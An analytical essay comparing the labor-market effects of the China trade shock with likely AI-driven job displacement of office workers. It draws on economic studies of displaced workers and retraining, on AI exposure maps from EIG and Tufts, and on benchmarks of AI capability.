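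AEI also argues, less convincingly, that there was no break in the trend, because the share of working-age Americans in manufacturing fell by 1.9 percent a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0 percent a year from 1999 to 2019. But the second figure averages the 2000s, when payroll records show that the country lost a third of its factory jobs, with the partial recovery that followed.

The evidence supports a loss of roughly one to two million jobs, though the true figure could be lower or higher. Even two million is well under half of the 5.7 million factory jobs that disappeared between 2000 and 2010, so machines, recessions and changing demand could explain much of the rest. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the study of persistence, noted that doubts about the national total do not weaken the evidence that some communities suffered for a long time.

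Economic models suggest that trade with China made the United States as a whole slightly richer, but Autor and colleagues calculate that average real income fell in a substantial number of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of how much consumers saved from lower prices.

### What displaced workers earned afterward

Town averages combine people who lost jobs with people who didn't, so measuring workers' losses requires following individuals. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan did this in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), using employment records from Pennsylvania. They studied people who had worked for an employer for at least six years and left while it was cutting much of its workforce. They compared these workers' earnings with those of similar people who had kept their jobs.

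The displaced workers were still earning about 25 percent less several years later. Their pay had begun to fall before they left, as their employers ran into trouble. Even those who found new jobs at similar companies had substantial losses, so a move to a worse industry can't fully explain the drop. Long-serving workers know a particular employer's machines, customers and procedures, and much of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Later research found that the losses are larger for people who lose their jobs in a recession, when many others are looking for work.

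In a 2014 study, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song compared how the China shock affected workers with different prior earnings. As EIG summarizes it, low-paid workers in highly exposed industries lost 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings over the next 16 years, relative to similar workers in less exposed industries. Middle-paid workers lost much less, and the highest-paid third lost essentially nothing.

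Timing seems to explain part of the difference. Better-paid workers tended to leave exposed companies early, while they could still choose where to go. Lower-paid workers were more likely to stay until a mass layoff, and then had to take worse jobs or stopped working. This is somewhat encouraging for office workers, since the people most exposed to AI tend to be better educated and better paid than those who competed with Chinese imports. But the better-paid factory workers could leave because other companies still wanted their skills. If AI reduced demand for office workers' skills throughout the economy, leaving early would help much less.

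### Training that raised earnings

General help for displaced workers has a poor record. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offers training and income support, helped some of the people who used it. But *On the persistence of the China shock* (Brookings, 2021) reports that the program's effect on average incomes in areas exposed to Chinese imports was "vanishingly small".

Sector-based training has done better. These programs pick an industry in which local employers are already hiring, then train people for specific jobs in it. According to Quartz, programs such as WorkAdvance and Project QUEST raised earnings by 11 to 40 percent, and the gains lasted well beyond graduation. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, prepared people for health care jobs. Nine years after enrolling, its participants were earning over $5,000 a year more than a comparison group. Researchers had assigned applicants to the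 two groups at random, so greater ambition among participants is unlikely to explain the difference.

WorkAdvance's cost is modest next to gains of that size. The research organization MDRC put it at roughly $5,200 to $6,700 per participant, which an earnings gain of $1,000 a year would match in five to seven years.

But these trials are a limited guide to what would help a laid-off 55-year-old machinist. Both programs mainly served low-income adults, many of whom had never held a well-paid job, and WorkAdvance screened applicants to select those likely to finish the course and get hired. A gain of $5,000 a year is large for a low-paid worker, but it may not restore the income of someone who lost a good factory job after decades in it.

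The programs also need employers with vacancies, and vacancies were scarce in exposed zones during the 2000s. Training 500 medical technicians in a town with 50 openings won't create 450 more jobs. Some trainees who are hired may also take jobs that other applicants would have gotten. Small trials can't show how large this effect would be if governments retrained hundreds of thousands of displaced workers.

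### Who got the new jobs

Some towns exposed to Chinese imports eventually added many jobs. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records linking workers to their employers to find out who filled those jobs. They compared commuting zones whose exposure differed by one standard deviation, and measured the change in jobs as a share of each zone's working-age population in 2000.

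By 2010, the more exposed zones had lost an additional 0.8 percentage points in manufacturing and gained 0.5 points in other industries. By 2019, the manufacturing loss had grown to 1.4 points and the gain in other industries to 3.5. These zones had more than replaced the jobs they lost, but their employment rate was still about 1 point lower than in less exposed zones.

The population also grew, so the number of jobs could rise even as the employment rate fell. Suppose a zone has 100,000 working-age people and 70,000 jobs, an employment rate of 70 percent. If it adds 2,100 jobs while its working-age population grows by 5,000, the rate falls to 68.7 percent.

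The size of that population growth is uncertain. In 2021, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that exposed zones lost people in some groups. The 2025 study, which used different data and adjustments, found that the working-age population grew by 3 to 5 percent more in the more exposed zones, mostly after 2010. Both studies found that the share of residents with jobs remained lower there.

The recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs. Many of the young adults were children in 2000. Women, college graduates and US-born Hispanic workers took a large share of the new jobs. More than half of the gross job growth was in health care and education, and much of the rest was in shops and restaurants. All of the net job growth was in industries that pay less than average for comparable workers.

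Former factory workers filled few of these jobs. Among people who worked in manufacturing in 2000, the share with a non-manufacturing job in the same zone in 2019 was 2.49 percentage points higher in the more exposed places. Factory workers made up only about a tenth of working-age adults, so this difference equals roughly 0.26 percent of the working-age population. Other industries added jobs equal to 3.5 percent of that population, more than ten times as many.

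Displaced workers also became less likely to move away. The share with a job in another commuting zone was 1.63 percentage points lower in the more exposed places. Autor and colleagues describe a town where the former factory workers grow older while a new generation arrives, partly to staff the clinics and stores that serve them.

In 2010, the employment rate of former factory workers was about 1 percentage point lower in exposed zones. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but this may be partly because the calculation drops people once they reach 65. Anyone older than 45 in 2000 was no longer counted by 2019.

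Autor and colleagues found that the former factory workers never fully recovered their lost earnings, even after they found work again. Those who had started in the bottom or middle third of earners became less likely to move up into well-paid work. For the middle third, this was true even of people who kept factory jobs in the same area. The top third had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019.

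Telephone operators, whose service job depended on speaking with customers, had a similar experience. In the early 1900s, this was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that made the change at different times.

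Most operator jobs disappeared, but young women who came of working age afterward were no less likely to be employed. Growth in clerical jobs and lower-paid service work, including some new kinds of job, made up for the lost positions. The younger women benefited because offices still needed people to type and file, work that AI can now largely do.

Ten years after the switches arrived, women who had been operators at the time were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have stopped working, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Employment among young women had recovered because a younger group found other jobs, but many of the operators never regained what they had lost.

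## Comparing workers exposed to AI with workers exposed to Chinese imports

The China shock caused little or no lasting loss of earnings for the best-paid third of factory workers. Economists disagree about whether office workers would fare as well if AI took over much of their work.

### Slok and Autor on the parallel

In a note from the investment firm Apollo (2026), its chief economist, Torsten Slok, writes that AI is "following the same playbook" as the China shock. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, US manufacturing suffered, but growth in services, exports and new businesses kept national unemployment low. Slok expects AI to destroy some white-collar jobs at first, then create more than enough work to replace them.

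Low unemployment is weak evidence for this view, because most of the fall in employment in areas exposed to Chinese imports did not show up in the unemployment rate. Slok may still be right that total employment will hold up, but former factory workers got few of the new jobs.

Slok also expects cheaper office work to attract more customers. In *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg, 2026), he compares AI to the steam engine. More efficient engines increased the use of coal because they made coal power cheap enough for many new purposes. Rogelberg gives the example of radiology, where AI has automated parts of the work while the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade. As Bessen found in textiles, jobs grow if sales rise faster than the labor needed for each unit falls. But steam engines couldn't run without coal, whereas extra demand for legal or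 accounting work would create jobs for lawyers and accountants only if AI couldn't do the work without them.

Autor rejects the parallel. He said on a podcast that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". MIT's *David Autor on AI's impact on jobs, expertise, and labor markets* (2025) dates the podcast to July 2025, ten months before Slok's note, so he was not replying to Slok. Autor later gave Nathan Gardels three reasons for his view, in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*.

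The first difference is that job losses from Chinese imports were concentrated in towns that made furniture, clothing or toys, while AI's effects will spread much more widely. Autor points out that the US has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone talking about a "clerical shock", because no city depended on them.

The second difference is that imports wiped out whole industries at once, while AI changes the tasks within jobs. Autor expects AI to eliminate some lines of work and create others without putting entire industries out of business.

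The third difference is how the change affects companies. A furniture maker facing Chinese competition suddenly had to match prices below its own costs. AI, by contrast, lets many companies produce the same output with fewer inputs, so they will welcome it.

Some of these differences are bad for workers. Autor expects AI to displace some of them, and a company that profits from a change has less reason to resist it than one that is losing customers. Because AI affects many industries at once, displaced workers may also struggle to find similar jobs in other industries. A bookkeeper at a furniture factory that closed could look for the same work at a hospital, but that is little help if hospitals are automating their bookkeeping too.

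### The Economic Innovation Group's comparison

Adam Ozimek, Jason Harrison and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, or EIG, compared the two groups. To measure exposure to China, they calculated how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output, and assigned each worker their industry's figure. About 82 percent of American workers, including everyone outside manufacturing, had no exposure. Another 14 percent worked in industries where the increase was below 15 percentage points.

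EIG treats the remaining 5 percent, about 6 million people, as highly exposed. They made up about a third of the manufacturing workforce. The increase was 77 points in footwear, 70 in toys and sporting goods, and 54 in computers and related equipment. Tires and electrical machinery only just qualified, at 15.

EIG measured exposure to AI by occupation instead of industry, using the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. Nobody knows how large that share must be before jobs are at risk, so EIG tried several cutoffs. Less than 1 percent of the workforce is highly exposed if the cutoff is 90 percent of tasks, compared with 27 percent if the cutoff is 50 percent.

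| | Highly exposed to Chinese imports | At least 50% of tasks exposed to AI | At least 90% of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workforce | 5% | 27% | Under 1% |
| High school diploma or less | About 60% | 17% | A third or less of the share with advanced degrees |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% | At least three times the share with a high school diploma or less |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% | Nearly two thirds |

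Americans became better educated between the two periods, but that explains only part of the education gap between workers exposed to imports and those exposed to AI. Workers highly exposed to imports were 10.4 percentage points more likely than the workforce of the early 1990s to have no education beyond high school. The groups exposed to AI are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely than the workforce of 2021 and 2022.

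Another part of the gap may come from how EIG defined the groups. The import measure covers everyone in an exposed industry, so it includes a toy company's engineers and accountants along with its assembly workers. The AI measure covers particular kinds of work, mostly office work.

EIG also found that the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had on average 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average. The zones most exposed to imports had less educated populations than average, while those most exposed to AI have more educated ones.

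EIG therefore infers that people and places exposed to AI should adapt more easily than those that competed with China. Educated workers are more willing to move, and EIG argues that their skills transfer more easily between jobs. Local economies also cope better when job losses are scattered than when they are concentrated. Even outside recessions, about 30 million American jobs disappear each year through layoffs and business closures, and most of the people who lose them find new ones. The few million jobs lost to China would have been a small addition to this turnover if they had been less concentrated in particular towns.

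The ratios make the geographic argument look stronger than it is, because they don't show how high the average is. Suppose that 5 percent of workers in an average zone are highly exposed to imports and 27 percent are highly exposed to AI, as in the country as a whole. A zone with 5.8 times the average exposure to imports would then have 29 percent of its workers highly exposed, and a zone with 1.2 times the average exposure to AI would have 32 percent. On these rough numbers, the average place would be nearly as exposed to AI as the worst-hit factory zones were to imports. Workers exposed to AI may well be less likely to lose their jobs than workers exposed to imports, but an even spread is reassuring only if the losses are small.

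### What the AI exposure measure counts

EIG took its AI measure from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started with a government database of 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters, and separately an early version of GPT-4, judged whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering its quality. They gave each task one of three labels:

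- **No exposure:** the model would save less than half the time or make the result worse.
- **Direct exposure:** a chatbot could halve the time without any extra software.
- **Exposure with software:** the model could halve the time only after someone built additional tools around it.

The results depend heavily on how one counts the last group, the tasks that need extra software. By the human ratings, 3 percent of workers have at least half their tasks exposed if these tasks are left out, about 19 percent if they count half as much as directly exposed tasks, and 49 percent if they count in full. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* later published in *Science* gives a similarly wide range, from 1.8 percent to just over 46 percent of jobs. EIG's 27 percent falls inside both ranges. Companies have since built much of the software that the raters had to imagine, so the lowest figures are now out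 of date.

EIG describes exposed tasks as those that can be "done by AI", which goes further than the definition. Suppose a worker spends half their time on exposed tasks and AI halves the time each one takes. The whole job then takes 75 percent as long, and the worker can produce a third more per hour. If AI did those tasks entirely by itself, the job would take half as long and output per hour would double. Eloundou and colleagues did find that their threshold corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it, but they did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

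The raters also had limited knowledge of the jobs. They included the researchers and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the group did not represent a diverse range of occupations. One of their calculations gave barbers reasonably high exposure, but in the Economic Innovation Group's interview *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026), Ozimek and the host use barbers as an example of people with very little exposure. Ozimek calls the measure "definitely guesswork" but prefers it to measures of current use because it is meant to be forward-looking.

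The exposure measure dates from early 2023, which limited how much of AI's later progress it could take into account. When the human raters began, the publicly available models were from the GPT-3.5 family. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations relying on science and critical thinking were less exposed, while those relying on writing and programming were more exposed. AI has since become much better at scientific and analytical work, so the measure probably understates exposure in some highly educated occupations. An update might make the exposed group look even more educated. That would strengthen EIG's description of these workers, but it wouldn't show that they would find new jobs.

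### Would education protect workers again?

Cardiff Garcia, the interview's host, raises the main objection to EIG's inference, which is that Chinese imports threatened less educated workers while AI threatens educated ones. Educated workers' past success in adapting may therefore be weak evidence of how they would cope with a shock to their own kind of work.

Ozimek replies with evidence from several other episodes. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, educated workers were less likely to lose their jobs, and those with the highest initial earnings were the least likely to be jobless in 2015. Better educated workers also recovered faster when coal mining declined. Since 1940, unemployment among the least educated third of workers has always been higher than among the most educated third, and usually at least twice as high. Ozimek adds that workers near the top of the job ladder can take a slightly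 worse job, whereas the only alternative for those at the bottom is unemployment.

None of these episodes specifically reduced demand for educated workers, so economists studying them can't separate the effect of education itself from the effect of demand for educated workers at the time. Ozimek acknowledges that weak demand for less skilled workers made the US economy more fragile during the China shock. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that computers were great for educated adults from the 1980s to 2020 but that "AI changes the game again".

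Some advantages of education don't depend on that demand. An accountant with savings can spend longer looking for work or pay to retrain, and is more likely to move to another city. Taking a less skilled job is a less reliable option. One displaced accountant can become a bookkeeper without much effect on anyone else, but hundreds of thousands would push down bookkeepers' pay or take their jobs, much as laid-off factory workers seem to have pushed down pay in shops and restaurants. The educated workers might stay employed while less educated ones bore much of the losses.

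Manning and Aguirre (2026) tested the inference more directly in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They rated 356 occupations, covering nearly 96 percent of the workforce, on how well their workers could handle losing a job. The ratings draw on workers' savings and age, the density of their local labor markets, and how easily their skills transfer to other work, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

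The results partly support EIG. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But Manning and Aguirre found that 6.1 million people, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are highly exposed and have low capacity to adapt. That is about as many people as EIG counts as highly exposed to Chinese imports. A favorable average for AI-exposed workers can therefore hide a vulnerable group of that size.

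Two of the four ingredients also depend on other employers still hiring. A paralegal's skills may transfer well to insurance or human resources, but AI can do much of the work in those fields too. A dense labor market normally offers more openings, but it will offer fewer if many local employers cut the same jobs at once.

An exposure score also doesn't show whether AI will take over the easy or the hard parts of a job, the difference that separated accounting clerks from inventory clerks. Autor's example of losing the hard part is taxi driving. Ride-hailing apps made it unnecessary to know a city's streets and brought drivers more competition. Workers' education would not be enough to predict how an exposed occupation will change.

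### If AI arrives faster or affects more people

EIG considers two ways its conclusion could be wrong. AI could displace workers much faster than imports did, since installing a software agent takes far less time than moving production to China. It could also affect far more people, since the 27 percent of the workforce exposed to AI is more than five times the share highly exposed to imports.

A rough calculation shows why speed matters. EIG cites estimates that the China shock eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs, equal to between a sixth and a third of the 6 million workers it counts as highly exposed. If the same share of 27 percent of today's payroll workers lost their jobs to AI, about 7 to 14 million jobs would disappear, though that share may be far too high or too low for AI. Spread over ten years, the losses would add roughly 1 million a year to the 30 million jobs that disappear annually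 anyway. Over two years, they would add about 4 to 7 million a year. Autor told Mounk that a labor market can accommodate a change of 10 percentage points over ten years but would struggle if it happened overnight.

EIG thinks a sudden, very large shock is unlikely because AI needs computing hardware. Data centers take time to build and face political opposition, and the price of information processing equipment has been rising at its fastest pace since 1959. Ozimek argues that replacing 5 to 15 million workers would require so much more computing that AI and energy prices would rise. These constraints are a good reason to expect delay, particularly while AI systems need a lot of computing for each task. They are a weaker reason to expect a small total effect, because companies can keep building data centers and developers can find ways to use less computing.

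EIG also argues that national policy can handle a national shock more easily than a local one. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could do little for a few factory towns while the rest of the economy was growing. If AI caused job losses across the country, lower interest rates could support spending in all the affected places. EIG expects job losses on that scale to come with rapid economic growth, which would increase demand for other workers. Ozimek adds that this growth would give the government more money to help people.

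Lower interest rates can prevent a spiral in which laid-off workers cut their spending and cause further layoffs, but they can't restore the value of a skill that AI supplies more cheaply. If companies responded to higher spending by buying more computing instead of hiring, the economy could grow without creating many jobs. Ozimek also suggests wage subsidies, which would make it cheaper to employ people, and expects that voters would demand help if a few people received most of the gains. Garcia notes that getting this policy wrong could lead to far more inequality than the China shock did.

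EIG concedes that comparisons with the China shock would be "pointless" if AI upended the labor market overnight. Its reassurance therefore applies to a moderate shock, in which many educated workers lose their jobs but employers elsewhere still want to hire educated people.

### Tufts University's map of job losses

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University, is much gloomier about where AI's effects will fall. It introduces an index of jobs at risk developed by Bhaskar Chakravorti and colleagues, who estimate that AI puts 9.3 million of 151 million jobs (about 6 percent) at risk over the next two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. They estimate losses of about 18 percent of jobs in the information industry and 16 percent in finance, compared with 4 percent in manufacturing and less than 1 percent in hotels and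 restaurants.

Knowledge-intensive places therefore rank as the most at risk. San Jose, Washington, San Francisco, Seattle and Boston rank high, as do university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor. In *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Jake Angelo, 2026), Chakravorti says that 14 knowledge-driven metropolitan areas face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas.

The index estimates jobs lost, whereas EIG's measure estimates time that AI could save. Digital Planet arrived at its estimates in several steps:

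1. Researchers used records of how people use two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, to estimate how much AI already automates each kind of work. They assumed that the most automated tasks were 25 percent automated.
2. They assumed that automation of every task follows the same S-shaped curve, and moved all tasks forward along it by the same distance.
3. They estimated how much work each occupation would lose and whether the remaining work would require more or less expertise. They converted these changes into job losses using the historical relationships that Autor and Thompson had found.
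4. They reduced the losses for physical occupations, in some cases to zero.

The second step raises a task that is 1 percent automated at the start to 60 percent, and one that starts at 10 percent to 94 percent. The methodology doesn't convert distance along the curve into years, so the two-to-five-year timeline is a judgment rather than a result of the calculation. The index also leaves out any jobs that AI creates, because Chakravorti and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate them. The 9.3 million is therefore not a forecast of how far total employment will fall.

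### Why the two maps disagree

EIG and Digital Planet both find that AI most affects places with more educated people. They disagree mainly about how unevenly the effects are spread, though their headlines suggest a wider disagreement.

EIG and Chakravorti disagree partly because they make different comparisons. EIG divides exposure in the ten most exposed zones by exposure in the average zone. Chakravorti's figure of 3.6 divides losses in knowledge-driven cities by losses in manufacturing areas, where losses are unusually low. Both methods could produce their different ratios from the same geographic pattern. In an invented example where knowledge-driven cities lost 9 percent of their jobs, the average place 6 percent and manufacturing areas 2.5 percent, the first method would give a ratio of 1.5 and the second 3.6.

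The methods also treat occupations differently. A nurse who could use AI to write patient notes in half the time adds to exposure in EIG's map, and nurses work everywhere. Digital Planet may estimate that hospitals will still need all their nurses because the job is physical. Excluding such jobs from the estimated losses leaves a larger share in cities with many programmers and analysts. The S-shaped curve can also turn small differences in current AI use into large differences in estimated job losses.

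Even so, Digital Planet's estimated job losses are much less concentrated geographically than the China shock was. The District of Columbia has the highest estimated loss of any state or similar jurisdiction, at 11.3 percent of jobs, less than twice the national average. The worst-hit zones in EIG's import comparison had almost six times the average. But the job losses from AI could be larger. In the earlier estimates for two imaginary zones, heavy exposure to Chinese imports eliminated about 14 more factory jobs for every 1,000 working-age people than light exposure did. Digital Planet's estimated average loss nationwide is about 60 of every 1,000 jobs, before counting any new ones.

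San Jose shows how much a city's recovery from job losses depends on whether other work for educated people keeps growing. It was among the places most exposed to Chinese imports, but Ozimek says it did well because its workforce was highly educated. When computer manufacturing moved abroad, its engineers and entrepreneurs could turn to software and design. Digital Planet now estimates that Silicon Valley faces the highest rate of job loss from AI of any major metropolitan area, and that software developers account for more of the expected national income loss than almost any other occupation.

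## Tests of AI systems: which human abilities are still scarce

San Jose's engineers could move from computer manufacturing to software because computers couldn't yet write software. Whether displaced office workers will be able to make a similar move depends on what AI still does badly. The "thinking" that once protected service jobs combined expert reasoning, everyday perception and movement, and dealing with people. By late 2026, AI could do a large and growing share of expert office work, though often unreliably. Robots remained much worse at handling unfamiliar objects, and the best-known tests of AI hardly covered dealing with people.

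### Whole projects from the freelance market

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI can complete a whole project that someone would otherwise pay a person to do, which an exposure score does not. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including architectural plans, product designs, video games and data analysis. Most of these professionals were freelancers on the website Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages, 28.9 hours and $633, are higher because some projects were very large.

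An AI system receives the written brief and files, then produces the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score is:

automation rate = projects where most evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's ÷ all projects

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Across all the systems, evaluators rejected many submissions for basic reasons. More than a third of the submissions were incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and about one in six had corrupted files.

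In November 2026 Anthropic's new model scored 41.3 percent on Mazeika and colleagues' test, or nearly a hundred projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent. The test includes more design, audio and video work than earlier tests, so the rise shows that AI's progress extends well beyond programming.

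The automation rate counts a $50 project the same as a $10,000 one. In 2025, the projects Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. If AI still does best on cheaper projects, it can do less than 41 percent of this work by value.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. METR then fits a curve, which can be written as:

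chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

Task length here means how long a person takes to do the task. The horizon is the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the model succeeds four times out of five on tasks a quarter as long as the horizon.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025.

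The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that differences in speed between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, which would put the 27-hour figure between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

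The horizon is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. A task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly any harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes, so the early growth in horizons looked more impressive than it was. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length, so this problem doesn't explain the increase from 1 hour to 27 hours.

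AI does much worse on the tasks that employees give it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

The gap is wider still when AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete at that rate. Estimates based on test scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Naam notes the objection that some of the failures may be on tasks nobody could have completed. Even so, a manager deciding whether to replace an employee would care more about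 the 12-minute figure than the 27-hour one.

### Work that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how far AI's expert reasoning has come. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The problem, about which calculations are too long to be practical, had been open since the late 1970s, and few people have ever had the expertise to attempt one like it. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

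Lean also gives AI developers an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which most employers lack. Developers can have a model attempt many problems and reward it for correct solutions, a method called reinforcement learning. The research organization Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this method is easy to use, and cautioned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

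AI has improved more slowly at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its staff score them. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

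Earlier computers took over tasks once a programmer could write down the rules. Current AI seems to improve fastest where a computer can check the result, even if nobody can explain how to reach it. Years of training therefore protect office workers less than they used to. A strategy consultant may be safer than a programmer because it takes years to find out whether a strategy worked.

### Physical work

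Robots still struggle with tasks most people find easy. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026), a paper on AI in factories, cites a 2025 study of π0, a robot-control model. Even after additional training for industrial work, the model succeeded on only about 60 percent of simple grasping tasks. When it had to place objects precisely, it missed by as much as 2.2 centimeters and 12.4 degrees.

The chance of failure grows with each step of a job. A housekeeping robot that picked up each object successfully 60 percent of the time would pick up five in a row only about 8 percent of the time. Trying again would help if it missed a towel, but not if it broke a glass.

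More recent results are better, but they come from simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a robotics test called RoboDojo Sim, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Progress in simulation can be an early sign of progress with real robots, since developers often train robot software in simulation first. But a simulation contains only the objects and accidents that its designers thought to include, and it doesn't show what a robot would cost a nursing home to buy, maintain and insure.

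For now, software is more capable than robots, which fits Baldwin's prediction that AI could move workers from offices back into manual work, much of which is low-paid.

Machines can also become able to do physical jobs that were beyond them for decades. In 2003, no one could program a car to drive through city traffic, but Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities. This doesn't show that home care robots are close, because roads have lanes, signals and traffic laws that make them more predictable than homes.

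### Dealing with people

The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. Even a perfect score would not show that AI could replace a tutor or a project manager.

AI can explain fractions clearly at any hour, but a tutor also has to notice when a child is pretending to understand, and persuade the child to come back next week. The most useful evidence would come from trials that randomly assign pupils to an AI or human tutor, then compare how much they learn and how many quit. Ratings of the conversation would be less informative, since a pleasant lesson may teach very little.

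The same distinction applies to other personal services. A therapist has to help patients get better, and a salesperson has to get customers to buy. A quick answer from software may satisfy a customer who asks for a refund, but one disputing a denied insurance claim needs someone with the authority to change the decision.

Zhang judges negotiation to be the part of factory coordination that current AI agents handle least well. They can bargain in games with fixed rules, but settling a dispute among a supplier, a sales team and a production manager is still a research problem. The obstacle may be partly practical, since much of what matters in such a dispute is never written down.

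AI might do many of these tasks well and still lose customers who prefer a human, but that preference is separate from ability.

### What the tests leave out

Even a high score on office work doesn't show that an employer would save money. A business that tries AI first has to pay for the attempt, check the result, and hire someone if the result isn't good enough. Trying AI first saves money only if:

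cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking < chance of success × cost of hiring a person

For a $200 project with a 41.3 percent chance of success, trying AI first saves an average of about $83 in freelancer fees. If the attempt costs $10, the client can spend up to $73 on checking before hiring the freelancer from the start becomes cheaper. The Index's evaluators took about 11 minutes to judge each submission, but they had a finished professional version to compare it with. An ordinary client wouldn't have one and might need to hire an expert to check the work.

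The cost of the attempt varies greatly. Anthropic cut its price per unit of text by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but Udinmwen reports that the AI researchers who use coding agents most heavily run up bills of up to $23,000 a day. Such spending may be worthwhile for a company building AI, but a small accounting firm could not afford it.

The tests also supply information that workers usually have to find for themselves. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief and its files contained enough to complete the project. An employee often has to discover that the official procedure is out of date, or that a particular customer always pays late. Knowing such things gives experienced staff an advantage over AI, though it may shrink as companies connect AI to their email, records and meetings.

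Responsibility is harder to transfer. When an engineer approves a bridge design, clients and courts know whom to blame if the bridge fails. An AI system can't lose a license or pay damages, so a company that uses one has to accept the liability itself or find a person who will. Laws can add to the company's obligations. Zhang notes that the European Union's AI Act requires businesses using high-risk systems to provide human oversight and keep logs, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

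Laws that require a human to approve work protect some jobs, but perhaps not many. Suppose twenty engineers each prepare and approve their own designs. If AI takes over the preparation, two engineers who only approve designs might be enough to meet the legal requirement. The number of jobs that remain depends on how carefully the engineers have to check each design.

### Is there another level of work above coordination?

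Zhang argues that AI will break a two-century pattern in which each wave of factory automation removed work at one level and added it at the level above. Mechanization displaced craft workers but created jobs for machine operators and supervisors. Later automation displaced operators but created jobs for engineers, schedulers and supply-chain coordinators. AI agents are now beginning to do the coordinating, and Zhang sees "no obvious next layer" for the people they displace.

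Zhang illustrates this with a factory that makes plastic housings for medical devices, where AI agents do work that engineers and planners do today. One agent reads a customer's order, proposes a design and flags walls that may not mold cleanly. Another finds that the best machine for a job is busy and splits the job between two other machines. A third detects that the parts are drifting out of shape and identifies last week's service on the cooling system as the likely cause.

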